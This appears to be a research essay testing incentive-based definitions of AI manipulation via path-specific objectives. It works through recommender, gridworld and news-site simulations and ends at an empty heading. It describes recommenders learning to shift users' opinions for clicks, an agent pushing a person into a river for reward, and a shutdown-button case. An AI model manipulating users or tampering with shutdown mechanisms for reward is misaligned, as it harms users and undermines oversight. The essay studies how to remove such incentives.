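# Path-specific objectives and incentive removal as tests of definitions of manipulation

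## How manipulation is defined as an incentive, and how removing the incentive tests the definition

Philosophers often describe manipulation as influence on a person that is neither coercion nor plain rational persuasion, but they disagree about what else defines it. This matters for AI because a system that learns from clicks, ratings or approval can learn to change the people who supply them, even if no designer asked for that. Detecting this behaviour, or training it away, requires a definition of manipulation that applies to machines.

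Under incentive-based definitions, an AI system manipulates a person when influencing the person's beliefs or preferences is a means to the system's reward. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists incentives as one of four properties that definitions of manipulation draw on, along with intent, covertness and harm. Incentives appeal to formally minded researchers because researchers can often infer an incentive from a system's objective and environment, without looking inside the system.

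Defining manipulation as an incentive also allows an experiment, because researchers have designed training methods that remove exactly this incentive and leave the rest of the task in place. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, group several of these methods as path-specific objectives, which reward only the part of an action's effect that does not run through a protected variable such as the user's preferences. If the incentive is what makes a system manipulative, training the system this way should end the manipulation and change little else.

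### A recommender that earns reward per click

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the running example of an algorithm that chooses a series of posts for a social media user and receives reward for every click. The designers want the algorithm to choose posts that suit the user's interests. They do not want it to make her clicks easy to predict by showing her polarising material. But the algorithm receives the same reward for a click whether the post suited the user all along or earlier posts changed her until it did.

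A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem like this one, with arrows that never form a cycle. It has three types of node. The agent acts at decision nodes and maximises the sum of the utility nodes, which have no outgoing arrows. Structure nodes represent the other relevant variables. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent observes when it decides, and all other arrows show causal influence.

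The diagram for the recommender has five nodes. The user arrives with her original opinions. The system has a model of those opinions and observes it when it makes its decision, which is what posts to show. The posts and the original opinions together produce the influenced opinions that the user holds afterwards, and the posts and the influenced opinions together produce the clicks, which are the utility. So the choice of posts reaches the clicks along two paths:

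- posts → clicks
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks

The direct path is the service the designers intended. People click on things they like, so an algorithm that knows what they like gets more clicks. The designers worry about the path through users' opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir strong emotions can raise the click rate later.

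Calculating anything from the graph requires a function for each node except the decision. The function sets the node's value from the nodes with arrows into it, plus random noise for whatever the model leaves out. Once the agent adopts a policy (a rule from observations to decisions), the graph and functions form an ordinary causal model, which can be used to work out what would have happened if some variable had been different.

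### The instrumental control incentive

Suppose the algorithm can show political or apolitical posts. How many clicks would the political posts get from a user with the opinions she would have had after reading apolitical posts? No actual user is ever in that state, since she cannot read one set of posts and have the opinions produced by another. The calculation is easy in the causal model, where one works out her opinions under apolitical posts, then puts them into the function for clicks while keeping the posts political. This is a nested counterfactual, because the counterfactual about clicks contains another about opinions.

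Everitt and colleagues build their definition on it. Let $D$ be the decision, $X$ the variable in question (here the influenced opinions) and $\mathcal{U}$ the total utility. Write $X_d$ for the value that $X$ would take under some decision $d$, and $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ for the utility when $X$ takes that value and everything else goes on as under the agent's actual policy. Let $o$ stand for what the agent observes before it decides. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$, given $o$, if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

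$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid o].$$

The incentive is present if replacing the opinions with those that a different choice of posts would have produced, and changing nothing else, would change the expected number of clicks. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues later explain this using an agent with two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other affects it in every other way. The incentive is present if the copy that acts through $X$ makes a difference to the utility.

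The formula requires a difference but doesn't specify its direction. An agent has the incentive if it gains by shifting an opinion, and also if it gains by leaving the opinion unchanged, because some other choice of posts would have shifted it and reduced clicks. A recommender that avoids a post because it would put the user off the whole subject therefore has an instrumental control incentive over her opinions, so the definition includes much of what is ordinarily called tact.

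For many purposes one can skip the calculation and look at the graph. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision permits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path

$$D \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to U,$$

where $U$ is a utility node. The proof that a path is necessary takes two lines. Without such a path, either the decision does not affect $X$, so that swapping in $X_d$ swaps in the value $X$ already had, or $X$ does not affect the utility, so that the swap goes unnoticed. The two sides of the inequality are then equal.

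Conversely, if the path exists, the theorem shows only that some choice of functions produces the incentive. Suppose every variable on the path is 0 or 1 and copies the variable before it, so that the utility equals the decision. The best decision is then 1, which gives a utility of 1, but if $X$ takes the value it would have had under the decision 0, the utility falls to 0. Other functions on the same graph may give no incentive. For example, if every available post shifts the user's opinion by the same amount, her opinion ends up the same whichever post the agent chooses, so the agent has no incentive to influence it, even though the post changes it.

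In the click recommender, only the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on a path of the required kind. The agent could get more clicks if it could set the user's original opinions (a property that decision theorists call value of control), but no arrow leads from the posts to those opinions, so they are not on such a path.

The definition has two limits. The graphical criterion is all or nothing, so it cannot rank a slight incentive below a strong one. The definition also deliberately excludes side effects. Everitt and colleagues state that even if every optimal policy affects $X$ in a particular way, there is no instrumental control incentive as long as $X$ has no influence on any utility.

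### From an incentive to a definition of manipulation

Everitt and colleagues use this definition of an incentive to define manipulation. They ask how one could maximise clicks without manipulating the user's opinions, and explain in a parenthesis that this means "without an instrumental control incentive on influenced user opinions". Farquhar and colleagues are more explicit. They assume that if an agent has an incentive over a variable and influences it, the influence is intentional, and they interpret removing the incentive as creating an agent that does not intend the influence. (*The Reasons that Agents Act*, from 2024, separates intention from incentive. It ties intention to the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, whereas the incentive concerns what optimal policies would gain or lose from control.) According to Carroll and colleagues, some researchers class all intentional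 influence on people as manipulative, whether or not it harms anyone.

Carroll and colleagues argue that an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system can have an incentive to manipulate but fail to act on it because it has too little data, training or capacity. A system with random initial weights could also, with extremely low probability, behave in a maximally manipulative way without an incentive.

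Both points are correct, but neither is a strong objection to the definition. The first can be answered by saying that a system manipulates when it has the incentive and acts on it. The second concerns a freak accident, and a definition that failed only in such cases would still be very good. Carroll and colleagues expect a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice to come from training incentives. A more serious counterexample would be a system that, through competent optimisation, reliably influences people in a way most would call manipulative, even though the incentive is demonstrably absent. Deliberately removing the incentive is one way to look for such a system.

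### Rewarding the clicks of an unchanged user

The incentive over opinions depends on two arrows, one from posts to opinions and one from opinions to clicks. The first is hard to remove because reading posts affects people. Everitt and colleagues cut the second by rewarding the algorithm for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, rather than for real clicks. The model represents the user before she sees the posts and stays frozen while the algorithm chooses. The posts still influence her opinions, but the reward no longer depends on those influenced opinions. No path therefore runs from the decision through them to the utility, and by the theorem the incentive is gone. The algorithm still has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks, so it favors posts that the user would have liked before her opinions were influenced.

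Whether this method removes the incentive or hides it is partly a question of wording. Carroll and colleagues would say that the designers have hidden it, because the agent now optimises using an inaccurate causal model in which its posts have no effect on part of the user's mind. In the real world, changed opinions still lead to more clicks, and the company still earns money from them. Farquhar and colleagues look instead at the causal diagram under which the trained agent is optimal, and the path does not exist in that diagram. Their usage fits here because the definition concerns means to the agent's own reward.

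Koen Holtman, who has worked on agent designs of this kind, gives a numerical example of the remedy. The agent chooses a sequence of five posts. The link to each post appears at the bottom of the one before, and a user who does not click the link leaves the site. She clicks a link to a cat post with probability 0.5. She clicks a link to a panda post with probability only 0.4, but once she has clicked one, her opinion of pandas changes and she clicks every later panda link with probability 1.

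Because the agent chooses the whole sequence at once, this is a single decision and the definition applies directly. Five cat posts bring an expected

$$0.5 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^3 + 0.5^4 + 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$$

clicks, since the user reaches each link only by clicking all the earlier ones. With five panda posts she either leaves at once or clicks everything, so the expectation is $0.4 \times 5 = 2.0$. Mixed sequences do worse than all pandas. An agent that earns reward for real clicks shows pandas.

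To check for the incentive, we keep the panda posts but give the user the opinions she would have had after cat posts, which are her original ones. She then clicks each panda link with probability 0.4, so the expected total is $0.4 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^3 + 0.4^4 + 0.4^5 \approx 0.66$. This differs from 2.0, so there is an instrumental control incentive on her opinion of pandas.

With the frozen preference model, the agent compares 0.66 for pandas with 0.97 for cats and shows cats. The user's opinion of pandas doesn't change. The agent no longer shows a worse post now to make the user more compliant later.

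### When the frozen model is not frozen

This assumes that the model predicts what the original user would do. Everitt and colleagues warn that the prediction must not include the effect of earlier posts, and Holtman's numbers show how easily this could happen. Suppose the site used to show everyone the panda sequence, and engineers now train the preference model on the logs. Of 1,000 users, 400 click the first panda link. Those 400 then see four more panda links each and click all of them. The logs contain 2,600 panda links and 2,000 clicks, a click rate of 77 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for cats. A model that learns this average will score panda posts above cat posts, and the agent will show pandas again, just as it did when it was rewarded for real clicks.

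In the diagram for a single choice of posts, no path leads from the agent's decision through this user's influenced opinions to the reward, as intended. But the influence on opinions still affects later rewards, through the training data of the model that supplies them. Everitt and colleagues describe the same pattern in actor–critic learning, a common form of reinforcement learning in which an actor chooses actions and a critic, trained to predict the real reward, scores them. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state of the world, although it has no instrumental control incentive over that state by the single-decision definition.

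Everitt and colleagues propose training the model on how many clicks each post gets when users see it on its own. With Holtman's numbers, that would recover the true 0.4. But a site that may learn from only one post per user has to discard most of its data, and its recommendations are likely to get worse.

### A changed opinion without an incentive

The following variant, which is not Holtman's, assumes that the preference model is perfect and that the user clicks the first panda link with probability 0.55 instead of 0.4. The rest of the example is unchanged.

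| Sequence | Expected real clicks | Expected clicks with opinions frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts, first click 0.4 (Holtman) | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| Five panda posts, first click 0.55 (variant) | 2.75 | 1.16 |

With opinions frozen, showing pandas scores 1.16 predicted clicks and showing cats scores 0.97, so the agent shows pandas. With probability 0.55, the user clicks, her opinion changes, and she reads panda posts for the rest of the sequence. The agent has no instrumental control incentive over her opinion, because replacing it with any other opinion would leave the predicted clicks at 1.16. Yet the agent shows the same five posts that a deliberate manipulator would show, and the user ends up in the same state.

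Removing the incentive by using the frozen model changes what the user sees only when her chance of clicking a first panda link is between about 0.19 and 0.5. Below that range, even an agent that expects to change her mind does not show pandas, and above it, even an agent that ignores this change shows them. The method does not measure how many real cases fall in this range. That depends on how often the content that changes people is also content they would have clicked on anyway, and for sensational or flattering material the overlap may well be large.

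### What can happen when the incentive goes

The test is an intervention on a system whose behaviour people would call manipulative before they have seen any diagrams. The experimenter changes the training to remove the incentive over the person's beliefs or preferences, keeps everything else as close to the original as possible, and observes the behaviour again. Four results are possible, and some can occur together.

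- The manipulation disappears, as in Holtman's original numbers. This is evidence for the definition, provided that the system still does its job. A recommender that shows nothing at all manipulates nobody and proves nothing.
- The manipulation persists as side-effect influence. The agent gains nothing from the change in the person, but the actions that serve its objective bring the change about anyway. The variant with 0.55 has this form.
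- The manipulation persists as rerouted influence. The change in the person still earns reward, through a path or a correlated variable that the new objective left open. The preference model trained on old logs is an instance. Another would be a company that builds ten recommenders with frozen preference models and keeps the one with the highest real revenue; Carroll and colleagues suspect that such outer loops of retraining and tuning can push systems towards manipulation even without reinforcement learning.
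- Harmless influence disappears too. Carroll and colleagues mention a system that chooses the order of mathematics exercises so as to improve learning. It has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless without it. Reward it for the answers that the student would have given with her original beliefs, and teaching earns nothing.

If removing the incentive also removes harmless influence, the definition is too broad, because it counted teaching as manipulation. If influence that arises as a side effect remains, the definition may be too narrow, but concluding this also requires judging that the remaining influence is still manipulation. If the influence continues by another route, the result is harder to interpret. A defender of the definition can reply that the incentive was never removed, because the designers protected the wrong variable or drew the diagram too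 small, and that a better diagram would show the missing path. This reply will often be right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the correct nodes and arrows for a given training setup are frequently ambiguous, and that the line between a person's beliefs and her preferences is unclear. But if defenders may redraw the diagram after every failure, the definition is of little use for predicting which systems will manipulate.

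The panda example can also serve as a case of lost harmless influence. Holtman's numbers don't show that the user is worse off for liking pandas. She might be someone who would never have picked a panda post on her own but loved them once she tried one. The agent with the frozen model shows her cats indefinitely. The numbers are the same whether her new taste is a welcome discovery or a compulsion, so the definition, which depends only on the numbers, treats both cases the same way.

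Whether removing the incentive makes a system safe is a different question, and it is the one that mainly concerns Farquhar and colleagues. They argue that removing the incentive leads to safe outcomes only if the protected variable is also stable, meaning that influence nobody is aiming for is unlikely to do harm. They note that their agent may still systematically affect the variable as a side effect, and they call proving stability an open challenge.

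Whether removing the incentive makes an agent safe is a separate question from whether the definition of manipulation is correct. If a slot-machine game replaces the pandas and the 0.55 stays the same, the agent with the frozen model will give more than half of its users a gambling habit. The method has then failed as a safety measure, but the definition may still be correct, since a person could reasonably hold that the agent manipulated no one and only offered people what they were already most inclined to choose, as a careless shopkeeper might. With its incentive removed, the mathematics tutor endangers no student, but the case still counts against the definition, because hardly anyone thought the tutor was manipulating its students.

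For this reason, the judgment of whether a case is manipulation has to come from outside the formalism, either from how people ordinarily use the word or from a rival account based on intent, covertness, harm or impact. Someone who concludes that the variant with 0.55 involves no manipulation because the incentive is absent has only restated the definition. If cases are judged this way, no result of the experiment could count against the definition.

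## A toy environment where removing the incentive works

Farquhar and colleagues first try their method in a toy environment with few enough states and actions to work out everything by hand. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent goes the long way round, it arrives after the ice cream has melted and gets a reward of only 1. The short way gives a reward of 10, but a person beside a river blocks it. The agent can barge this person into the river.

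| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| Short way | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | person goes into the river, reward 0 | reward 0 |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and earns a reward of 10. Pushing people into rivers is violence rather than manipulation, but the agent still changes something about a person as a means to its reward. It changes the person's position, just as the click recommender changed the user's opinions.

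### Which part of the world to protect

The method starts by splitting the state of the environment into a robust state, $S$, which the agent may use as it likes, and a delicate state, $Z$, which the designers want to protect. Farquhar and colleagues call a state delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable.

A state is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for it. Sometimes nobody has a defensible ranking of its values, such as which political opinions a recommender should be rewarded for. Sometimes people agree on a ranking but do not trust the designers to write it down. The reward may be unenforceable because the state is the machinery that computes it, so an agent that alters the machinery no longer receives the penalty. The law may forbid a reward, such as one for a trading agent that moves a market price. Designers may also leave something out of the reward on purpose, much as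 judges have to apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

A state is manipulable if deliberate action can easily bring about harm through it, and stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. A state can be both, like a project on a website that makes users type a phrase such as "Delete my_repo" before deleting it. This prevents accidental deletion but does not stop someone who wants to delete the project. Path-specific objectives suit such states because they remove the incentive for deliberate harm and rely on stability to make harmful side effects unlikely.

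The person's position in the barging example isn't subtle. A penalty of 11 for each push would bring the ordinary agent's return down to −1, and it would stop pushing. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they chose a case with an obvious correct reward so they could use that reward to grade the agent, which never receives it.

### The objective, step by step

At each decision, the agent's score for an action comes from the following calculation.

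1. Fix a default action $\bar a$, and the policy $\pi$ that the agent expects to follow afterwards.
2. Work out how the delicate state would develop if the agent took the default action. Call the result $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$.
3. For each available action $a$, work out the return (the total reward) with $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ substituted for the delicate state at every later step.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected return under this substitution.

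In symbols, the path-specific objective is

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},a}(\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ stands for all the random noise and $G'$ for the causal influence diagram with some arrows removed. Strictly, the two sides differ by a constant, the return under the default action. It is the same for every $a$, so it doesn't affect the choice.

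The underlying idea comes from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). Pearl considers a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. A manufacturer who can eliminate the headaches wants to know what effect the drug would have without them. This is the effect the drug would have if each patient took it with the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. Pearl's general definition switches off any chosen set of arrows in the causal graph. Variables pass on the values they would have had under the reference action along these arrows, while the new action has its usual effect along all the others. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the action in this altered model.

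A short proof shows that the incentive disappears. In the full diagram, the action and both parts of the state influence both parts of the next state. The reduced diagram $G'$ omits the arrows from actions and from robust states to later delicate states. Removing only the arrows from actions would not be enough. Suppose the agent could loosen a plank, and the person would fall in on stepping on it. The plank belongs to the robust state, so a path would still run from the action through the plank and the person's position to the reward. With both sets of arrows removed, no directed path leads from the action to any later delicate state, so by the graphical criterion of Everitt and colleagues, there is no instrumental control incentive over those states. By Pearl's definition, an agent that is optimal under the path-specific objective is also optimal for the ordinary return in the altered model,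 so its incentives should be read from the reduced diagram.

The arrows out of the delicate state remain, so the agent still accounts for where the person is. Farquhar and colleagues treat the frozen preference model as the special case of this scheme in which the substituted value is fixed.

### Choosing the default

The designers still have to decide what to substitute. Farquhar and colleagues offer three options.

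| Option | Substituted value | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | what the delicate state would become under a trusted policy | a good simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | what it would become under a rule that the designers supply | knowledge of how the state usually changes |
| Fixed state | a recorded value, such as the present one | a reason to expect little change |

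They consider the policy baseline the most principled and regard the other two as heuristics. In the barging example, all three give the same answer if the trusted policy doesn't push anyone. The answers would differ if the person were about to wander off. An agent with a fixed state would set out on the long way at once. A policy baseline that simulated standing still would show that the short way was about to clear, so it would be worth waiting for the 10. If the trusted policy pushed people, the agent would plan to use the short way even though nobody had cleared it.

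Whichever option is used, the substituted value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, because that would restore the path. Farquhar and colleagues add that it must not depend on the agent's current policy either, or the usual guarantees that training converges no longer apply.

An earlier proposal has exactly this dependence. Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an idea of Chris Olah's for an agent that pursues an outcome $C$ but ignores its own effect on $C$ through a channel $B$. If $d$ is the agent's actual distribution over actions and $d'$ an alternative, the alternative scores

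$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}_{A\sim d,\;A'\sim d',\;B\sim P(B\mid do(A)),\;C\sim P(C\mid do(A'),\,do(B))}\,[U(C)].$$

The channel behaves as if the agent had acted on $d$, and the rest of the world behaves as if the agent had acted on $d'$. The distribution $d$ is optimal if no alternative $d'$ scores higher than $d$ under this setup. Since $d$ appears on both sides of the comparison, a solution resembles an equilibrium in a game.

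Taylor illustrates this with a shutdown button. The AI can shut down at once, press the button itself and then shut down, make ten paperclips (which leads to a press of the button), or destroy the button and make nine. Without a press, its utility is the number of paperclips. With a press, utility is 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button itself and 0 for either way of making paperclips. No single action is optimal. If the AI makes ten paperclips, the button is pressed, and given a press, shutting down would have been better. If it shuts down at once, the button is not pressed, and given no press, making ten paperclips would have been better. The only solution is to choose each of these two actions with probability one half, which makes their scores equal. The AI then has no reason to tamper with the button, but its actual utility is always 0, because it either shuts down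 without a press, having made no paperclips, or makes paperclips and the button is pressed. A default chosen independently of the agent's policy avoids this circularity.

### Why experiments cannot measure the effect

The calculation takes the delicate state from one course of events and everything else from another. For the aspirin example, Pearl notes that a direct measurement would require testing the same patients twice, once with the drug and once without. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, call such quantities cross-world, because they combine a patient's response in one hypothetical world with her response in another. Suppose $Y$ is the outcome and $M$ the intermediate variable, and let $Y(a, M(a'))$ be the outcome under treatment $a$ with $M$ as it would have been under treatment $a'$. If the two responses are statistically independent, then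 in the simplest case

$$P\big(Y(a,M(a'))=y\big)=\sum_m P(y\mid a,m)\,P(m\mid a'),$$

and a randomised trial can supply both factors on the right. No study can check the independence, however. Causal influence diagrams of the kind used here assume it from the start, by making the noise in each variable independent of the noise in the others.

With this assumption, effects over a single time step can be estimated. Over several steps the assumption is not enough, and the plank shows why. To work out the person's position, the calculation must treat the plank as sound, as it would be under the default action. To work out everything else, it must treat the same plank as loose. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a recanting witness, because it changes its story. They prove that, with independent noise, experiments determine a path-specific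 effect exactly when the diagram contains no recanting witness. (Farquhar and colleagues reverse this condition when they restate it, but they apply it correctly to the robust state after one step.)

The proof by Avin and colleagues rests on two models that no experiment can distinguish. To use their medical example, suppose a drug can cause pneumonia and doctors give antibiotics to every patient who has it. Patients come in three equally common types.

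| | World 1, with drug | World 1, without | World 2, with drug | World 2, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | healthy | pneumonia | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| Type 2 | pneumonia | healthy | pneumonia | healthy |
| Type 3 | pneumonia | healthy | healthy | healthy |

In both worlds, two thirds of patients get pneumonia with the drug and one third without it, so every trial gives the same result. If patients took the drug but received antibiotics as though they hadn't, nobody with pneumonia in World 1 would receive antibiotics, because none of these patients would have been ill without the drug. In World 2, half of the patients with pneumonia would receive them. Survival can therefore differ between the worlds, although no trial can distinguish them. The general problem remains open, and *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) describes such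 effects as impossible to estimate without stronger assumptions.

A simulator makes the second test of the same patient possible. The programmer can store the random draws, run the default action, record the delicate state, and then run the candidate action with the same draws and the recorded state written in. With real people, designers have to approximate. Even a poor approximation removes the incentive as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's action, so an experimenter testing the definition doesn't need an exact one. But what the agent then does may depend heavily on the approximation.

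### The agent that takes the long way

In the barging example, Farquhar and colleagues hold the person's position fixed at "on the path". The short way then achieves nothing and barging has no effect, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1.

This result needs a small penalty for delay, which the table of rewards leaves out. The objective removes the incentive to push the person but doesn't discourage pushing. Without the delay penalty, pushing first and then taking the long way also scores 1, because the calculation ignores how the push changes the person's position. An agent that chose this option would push the person in, observe that the short way was now open, and take it to collect 10.

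In the second version of the experiment, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of taking a random action at each step. It sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident, and at its next decision it finds the person already there and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues report an average return of 1.43, or 0.9 if 11 is subtracted for each push. They don't specify how the random action is drawn, which affects the result.

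Suppose that a random action is equally likely to be either of the two actions that have an effect at that moment: the long way and barging when the person is on the path, and the two ways to the ice cream when the person is in the river. The agent then does the wrong thing 5 per cent of the time. Once the person is in the river, the expected reward is

$$0.95\times 10+0.05\times 1=9.55.$$

From the start, it is

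$$0.95\times 1+0.05\times 9.55\approx 1.43,$$

and with the cost of a push included,

$$0.95\times 1+0.05\times(9.55-11)\approx 0.88.$$

Other assumptions give different numbers. In the last two rows of the next table, a random action can also waste a move, after which the agent tries again, and only a push that moves the person carries the penalty of 11.

| Random action drawn evenly from | Return | Return if a push costs 11 |
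|---|---|---|
| the two actions with an effect | 1.43 | 0.88 |
| the two actions the agent didn't choose | 1.45 | 0.87 |
| all three actions | 1.30 | 0.92 |

Of these, only the first reproduces both reported figures after rounding.

The agent's behaviour after an accident also depends on which state is fixed. Farquhar and colleagues mention both the initial state and the present one, but the agent takes the short way only if the present state is fixed. With the initial state fixed, it would go on treating the person as standing on the path, and would take the long way even though the short cut is open. On the first assumption about random actions, its return with the harm from pushes subtracted would fall from 0.88 to 0.47. The agent would give up most of the benefit of the push without undoing the harm.

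Commenters under Taylor's post disagreed about whether an agent that ignores a channel should still react to news about it. One described an AI that sees a coin flip and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Heads means that the button will be pressed. Paperclips are worth something only if the button is pressed, and staples only if it isn't. Taylor's rule draws the state of the button afresh, so the AI ignores the coin and always makes whichever product is worth more. Another commenter replied that this was the desired behaviour, since the coin matters only through the button. The first wanted an AI that responds to signs of a shutdown without trying to influence whether it happens. Fixing the present state gives the barging agent something close to this, since the agent adapts to the person's position but never plans to change it.

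### What the example shows about the definition

The deterministic case gives the favourable result from the list of possible outcomes. When the designers remove the incentive, the objectionable behaviour stops and the agent still reaches the ice cream, although it has melted.

The accidental pushes do not count against the definition either. An agent that takes the short way while someone struggles in the water is callous, but benefiting from an accident differs from causing one in order to benefit. The definition correctly distinguishes the two, as most people would when judging a human.

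The distinction is harder to maintain if somebody else chooses the agent's error rate. Let $h$ be the chance of a wrong action, which was 0.05 above. On the same assumption about random actions, the expected return is $1+9h-9h^2$, which rises until $h=0.5$, where the agent acts entirely at random and earns 3.25. With the penalty for pushes included, the return is $1-2h-9h^2$, which falls throughout that range, to −2.25 at $h=0.5$. Engineers who tuned $h$ by the reward actually collected would therefore end up with an agent that pushes the person into the river half the time. The incentive to push would lie in the tuning and not in any of the agent's own decisions, as with the company that keeps whichever of its ten recommenders earns the most.

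Two features make the original example easy. First, the protected variable is a single visible fact with two possible values, so the designers know what to hold fixed and can check whether it has changed. Second, pushing only serves to open the short route, so once that benefit stops counting, even a slight penalty for delay prevents it.

A small change removes the second feature. Suppose the agent also earns 0.5 for the shove itself, because a coin drops out of the person's pocket. With the person's position held fixed and only a slight penalty for delay, barging and then taking the long way scores almost 1.5, compared with 1 for leaving at once, so the agent barges. It then finds the short way open and earns 10.5 in all. The person ends up in the river every time, even though the agent has no instrumental control incentive over the person's position.

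Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls this broader tendency an impact incentive. It covers an agent's influence on a variable whether the influence serves the agent's utility or is a side effect. In the original example, training removes both kinds of incentive, so the result does not favour either concept. In the version with the coin, only the impact incentive remains after training. The content recommender that Farquhar and colleagues simulate in the gridworld paper resembles this second version, because showing users what they already like also makes them like it more.

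## A simulated recommender where preferences drift anyway

Farquhar and colleagues ran the second test of their method on a simulated news site from earlier work on recommenders that improve their results by changing their users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that a site can make its click predictions more accurate either by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. They regard the second as a form of cheating.

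### Users who come to like what they see

The site has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type $x$ has a loyalty $g_x$, which determines how often users of that type visit, and ten interests $W_{x,1},\dots,W_{x,10}$, one for each type of article. At every step a user arrives, the recommender puts an article of some type $\hat y$ in the top position, and the user clicks on something. Her type then changes in two ways:

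$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\,W_{x,\hat y}, \qquad W_{x,\hat y} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat y} + 0.003.$$

The simulation then rescales the ten interests so that their squares add up to 1 again. Gaining interest in one topic therefore reduces interest in the other nine.

The loyalty rule reflects people's tendency to return to sites that show them what they like. The interest rule is based on the illusory truth effect, in which people become more likely to believe a claim because they have seen it before. This rule raises interest in the top article's topic, whatever that topic is. Krueger and colleagues call the environment extremely crude and stress that it contains drift by construction. They wanted to know whether changing the training method could make the drift faster or larger.

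(Their published equations seem to omit something. Under the formula that turns interests into clicks, even a user who cares about a single topic would click on it only 23 per cent of the time, yet the recommenders reach accuracies above 60 per cent. Farquhar and colleagues avoid the problem by using the interest itself as the chance of a click.)

### How copying the best recommenders rewards drift

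Each recommender is a small neural network that learns by gradient descent to predict clicks. Training improves each prediction without regard to how a recommendation will affect users later. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive to change users is present, because changing users would make predictions more accurate. But they say this incentive is hidden from the network, which would not learn to act on it however long it trained.

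Twenty networks run in parallel, each with its own copy of the site. Every ten steps, a procedure called population-based training ranks them by accuracy and overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Suppose one network happens to show its users the same topic repeatedly. The users' interests narrow, the network's predictions improve, and the procedure copies it. This way of recommending spreads through the population because the ranking rewards the effects of the network's earlier recommendations, even though the network never planned ahead.

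Krueger and colleagues isolate the mechanism in a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. An agent that learns only from its immediate reward should always defect, and it almost always does when there is no copying. With copying, agents in large populations often learn to cooperate, because those that cooperated a step earlier have higher rewards when the agents are ranked.

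On the news site, copying makes accuracy rise faster, but users' interests also change faster and end up further from where they started. The mix of users also shifts, until a single type typically accounts for nearly all visits after a few hundred steps. Because more accurate networks cause more drift anyway, Krueger and colleagues also compare networks of equal accuracy. Copying adds drift only above about 60 per cent accuracy. Below that level, drift is slightly lower with copying.

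Their remedy, context swapping, moves every network to a different copy of the site at each step, so if a network narrows its users' interests, a rival gets the benefit. If there are more copies of the site than steps between rankings, no network meets the same users twice before the next ranking. In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping reduces cooperation nearly to the level without copying, although populations of ten agents ranked at every step still cooperate up to 20 per cent of the time.

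Krueger and colleagues report that, with copying in place, swapping has no significant effect on the speed or extent of the drift on the news site. They suggest that the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies of the site start with identical users but become different over time, so a good recommendation in one copy may be bad in the next. Farquhar and colleagues add that the networks eventually return to the same copies, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

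### Ranking networks by the clicks of unchanged users

Farquhar and colleagues treat users' interests as the delicate state. They leave loyalty unprotected, since a site may fairly earn it through good service. Their version keeps the 10 user types, 10 article types and 20 environments. They run it for 2,000 steps, with 10 recommendations per step, and repeat it with 100 random seeds.

The path-specific objective applies only at the copying step. The procedure ranks the networks by the clicks their recommendations would earn from users with substituted interests, and each of the three baselines substitutes different interests.

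| Baseline | Interests used for the ranking |
|---|---|
| Fixed state | those the users started with |
| Policy baseline | those they would have developed if the site had chosen topics at random |
| State baseline | those they would have if each user's favourite topic grew slightly at every step |

All three slow the drift by similar amounts, with the policy baseline marginally ahead. Accuracy hardly falls, loyalty changes at the same rate as before, and training takes less than 15 per cent longer. But the users' interests still drift, as they do somewhat even when a recommender that learns nothing picks topics at random. Context swapping starts with less drift and ends with more. Farquhar and colleagues plot the distance between starting and current interests but don't state the size of the reduction, so the experiment supports the claim that drift slows but not a specific percentage.

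The baselines agree even though they rest on incompatible assumptions about how tastes develop. Tastes stay the same under the fixed state, even out under the policy baseline, and sharpen under the state baseline. But in all three cases, the network's own recommendations cannot affect the interests used to rank it. The reduction in drift therefore probably comes from removing that influence, not from a good guess about what users would naturally come to like.

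### Why the drift continues

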